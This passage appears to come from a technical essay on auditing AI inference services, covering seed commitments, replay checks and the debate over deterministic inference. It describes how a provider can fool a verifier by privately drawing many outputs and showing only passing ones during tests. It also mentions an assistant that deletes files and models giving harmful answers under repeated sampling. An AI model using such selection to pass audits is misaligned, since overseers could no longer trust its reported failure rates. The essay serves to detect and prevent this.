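A provider can mislead a verifier even with the advertised model, correct probabilities and a good random number generator. Suppose 10% of the model's outputs fail the specification. For each request, the provider privately draws ten outputs with different seeds and shows one that passes. The customer sees a failure only when all ten fail, which has probability

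0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. If the provider then reveals the seed of the output it showed, Token-DiFR finds nothing wrong, because the model really did produce that output from that seed.

A provider with n private draws can use this method to reduce an event's probability from p to pⁿ or raise it to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Private draws | Failures shown if the provider avoids them | Failures shown if the provider seeks them |
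|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 65% |

A provider can legitimately improve a service by showing the best of several outputs, if it does so for every customer. The failure rate then describes the whole service, including the selection. The rate is misleading if the provider selects outputs only during a test or presents the rate as the model's own. A tester who sees 1,000 clean runs would calculate an upper bound of 0.299% on the failure rate, while ordinary users could see failures 10% of the time.

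A verifier with a copy of the model can detect this kind of selection by comparing frequencies. If 10% of the verifier's own samples fail, the probability that 100 unselected outputs from the provider would all pass is only 0.003%. But the verifier could miss a selection rule that it doesn't think to test for.

### Committing to the seed

The provider can't choose among seeds if the seed is fixed before the provider knows which output that seed will produce. A standard cryptographic commitment can fix it using a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a number but practically impossible to reverse or to match with a different number.

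1. Before seeing the prompt, the provider picks a long secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. The customer sends the prompt, a request number and a random number of their own.
3. The provider hashes the two random numbers together with the request number, and uses the result as the seed.
4. Later, the provider reveals its secret number. The verifier checks it against the published hash, recomputes the seed and replays the run.

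Both random numbers are necessary. If the provider alone chose the seed, it could try many seeds on prompts it expected to receive. If the customer alone chose it, a customer with a copy of the model could search for a seed that makes the assistant produce a deletion, which would take about 600 tries, and then blame the provider.

With one seed per request, the model in the example again fails 10% of the time. But the provider can still avoid showing a failure. It can claim that the server crashed, so the verifier should count missing outputs as failures. It can also try ten different hidden instructions instead of ten seeds, so the commitment has to cover the model version, the decoder and everything in the context that the customer doesn't supply. The customer must also control the request numbers, or the provider could run one prompt under several numbers and report the best result. Alimoğlu's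 protocol has a similar gap, because it can't stop someone from registering one run under two descriptions. It also assumes, but doesn't enforce, that the threshold was fixed before the output existed.

Numerical noise can also let the provider select among outputs. If an answer contains ten near ties and the verifier would accept either token at each, the provider could choose among up to 1,024 versions of the answer. Using batch-invariant routines or LLM-42 removes this choice if the verifier uses the same system and requires an exact match.

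### The objection to deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference hides how a model behaves, because a model defines a distribution over outputs and one fixed output per prompt reveals little about that distribution. They report that evaluations based on a single deterministic answer underestimate both what models can do and how often they fail, and that rare dangerous outputs appear only with many samples and varied prompts. They would rather have providers keep the distribution of outputs and the meaning of the answers stable than make every run identical.

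Greedy decoding would make the assistant choose ANSWER every time, so testing it this way would never reveal that it can delete files. This is a strong argument against judging a model by its greedy output. Angell and colleagues found the same problem in real models, which gave harmful answers to far more requests under repeated sampling than under greedy decoding.

Repeatable computation doesn't require greedy decoding, so the need for sampling is a weak argument against it. A tester can run the assistant with 10,000 different seeds on a deterministic server, observe deletions at about the usual rate and replay each one exactly. Turning off batch invariance would be a poor substitute for sampling, because at temperature zero numerical noise changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied.

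Replay tests whether a particular output came from the stated model, decoder and seed. Testing many seeds estimates how often the system fails. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability helps with debugging and some audits. Gond and colleagues make it optional in LLM-42 because many uses benefit from varied outputs.

### What each kind of access can support

The table assumes that the verifier knows the prompt and has a reliable checker.

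| The verifier has | What the verifier can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | A bound on the failure rate of the outputs shown, under the conditions tested | How the provider drew or selected them |
| Token probabilities from the provider | Bounds on the model's failure rate, if the reported probabilities are correct | Whether the provider sampled from them |
| A seed but no weights | Whether the service repeats its output for that seed | Whether it ran the model again or returned a stored answer |
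| Weights but no seed | The model's output probabilities, and whether many outputs are consistent with them | How the provider produced a particular output |
| Weights and a seed revealed afterwards | Whether an output matches the model and decoder, within numerical noise | How many other seeds the provider tried |
| Weights and a seed committed beforehand | Whether the output came from the only permitted seed, within numerical noise | Whether recorded outside data are true |

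In the fourth and fifth rows, the verifier must also know the decoder and any hidden instructions, and in the last row the commitment must cover them. A matching replay is evidence about only one output, so even in the last row the verifier needs many runs or a calculation from the token probabilities to bound the failure rate.

Providers of closed models don't publish their weights, so their customers can't run the checks in the last three rows themselves. An outside auditor with access to the weights could run them, but the customers would have to trust the auditor.
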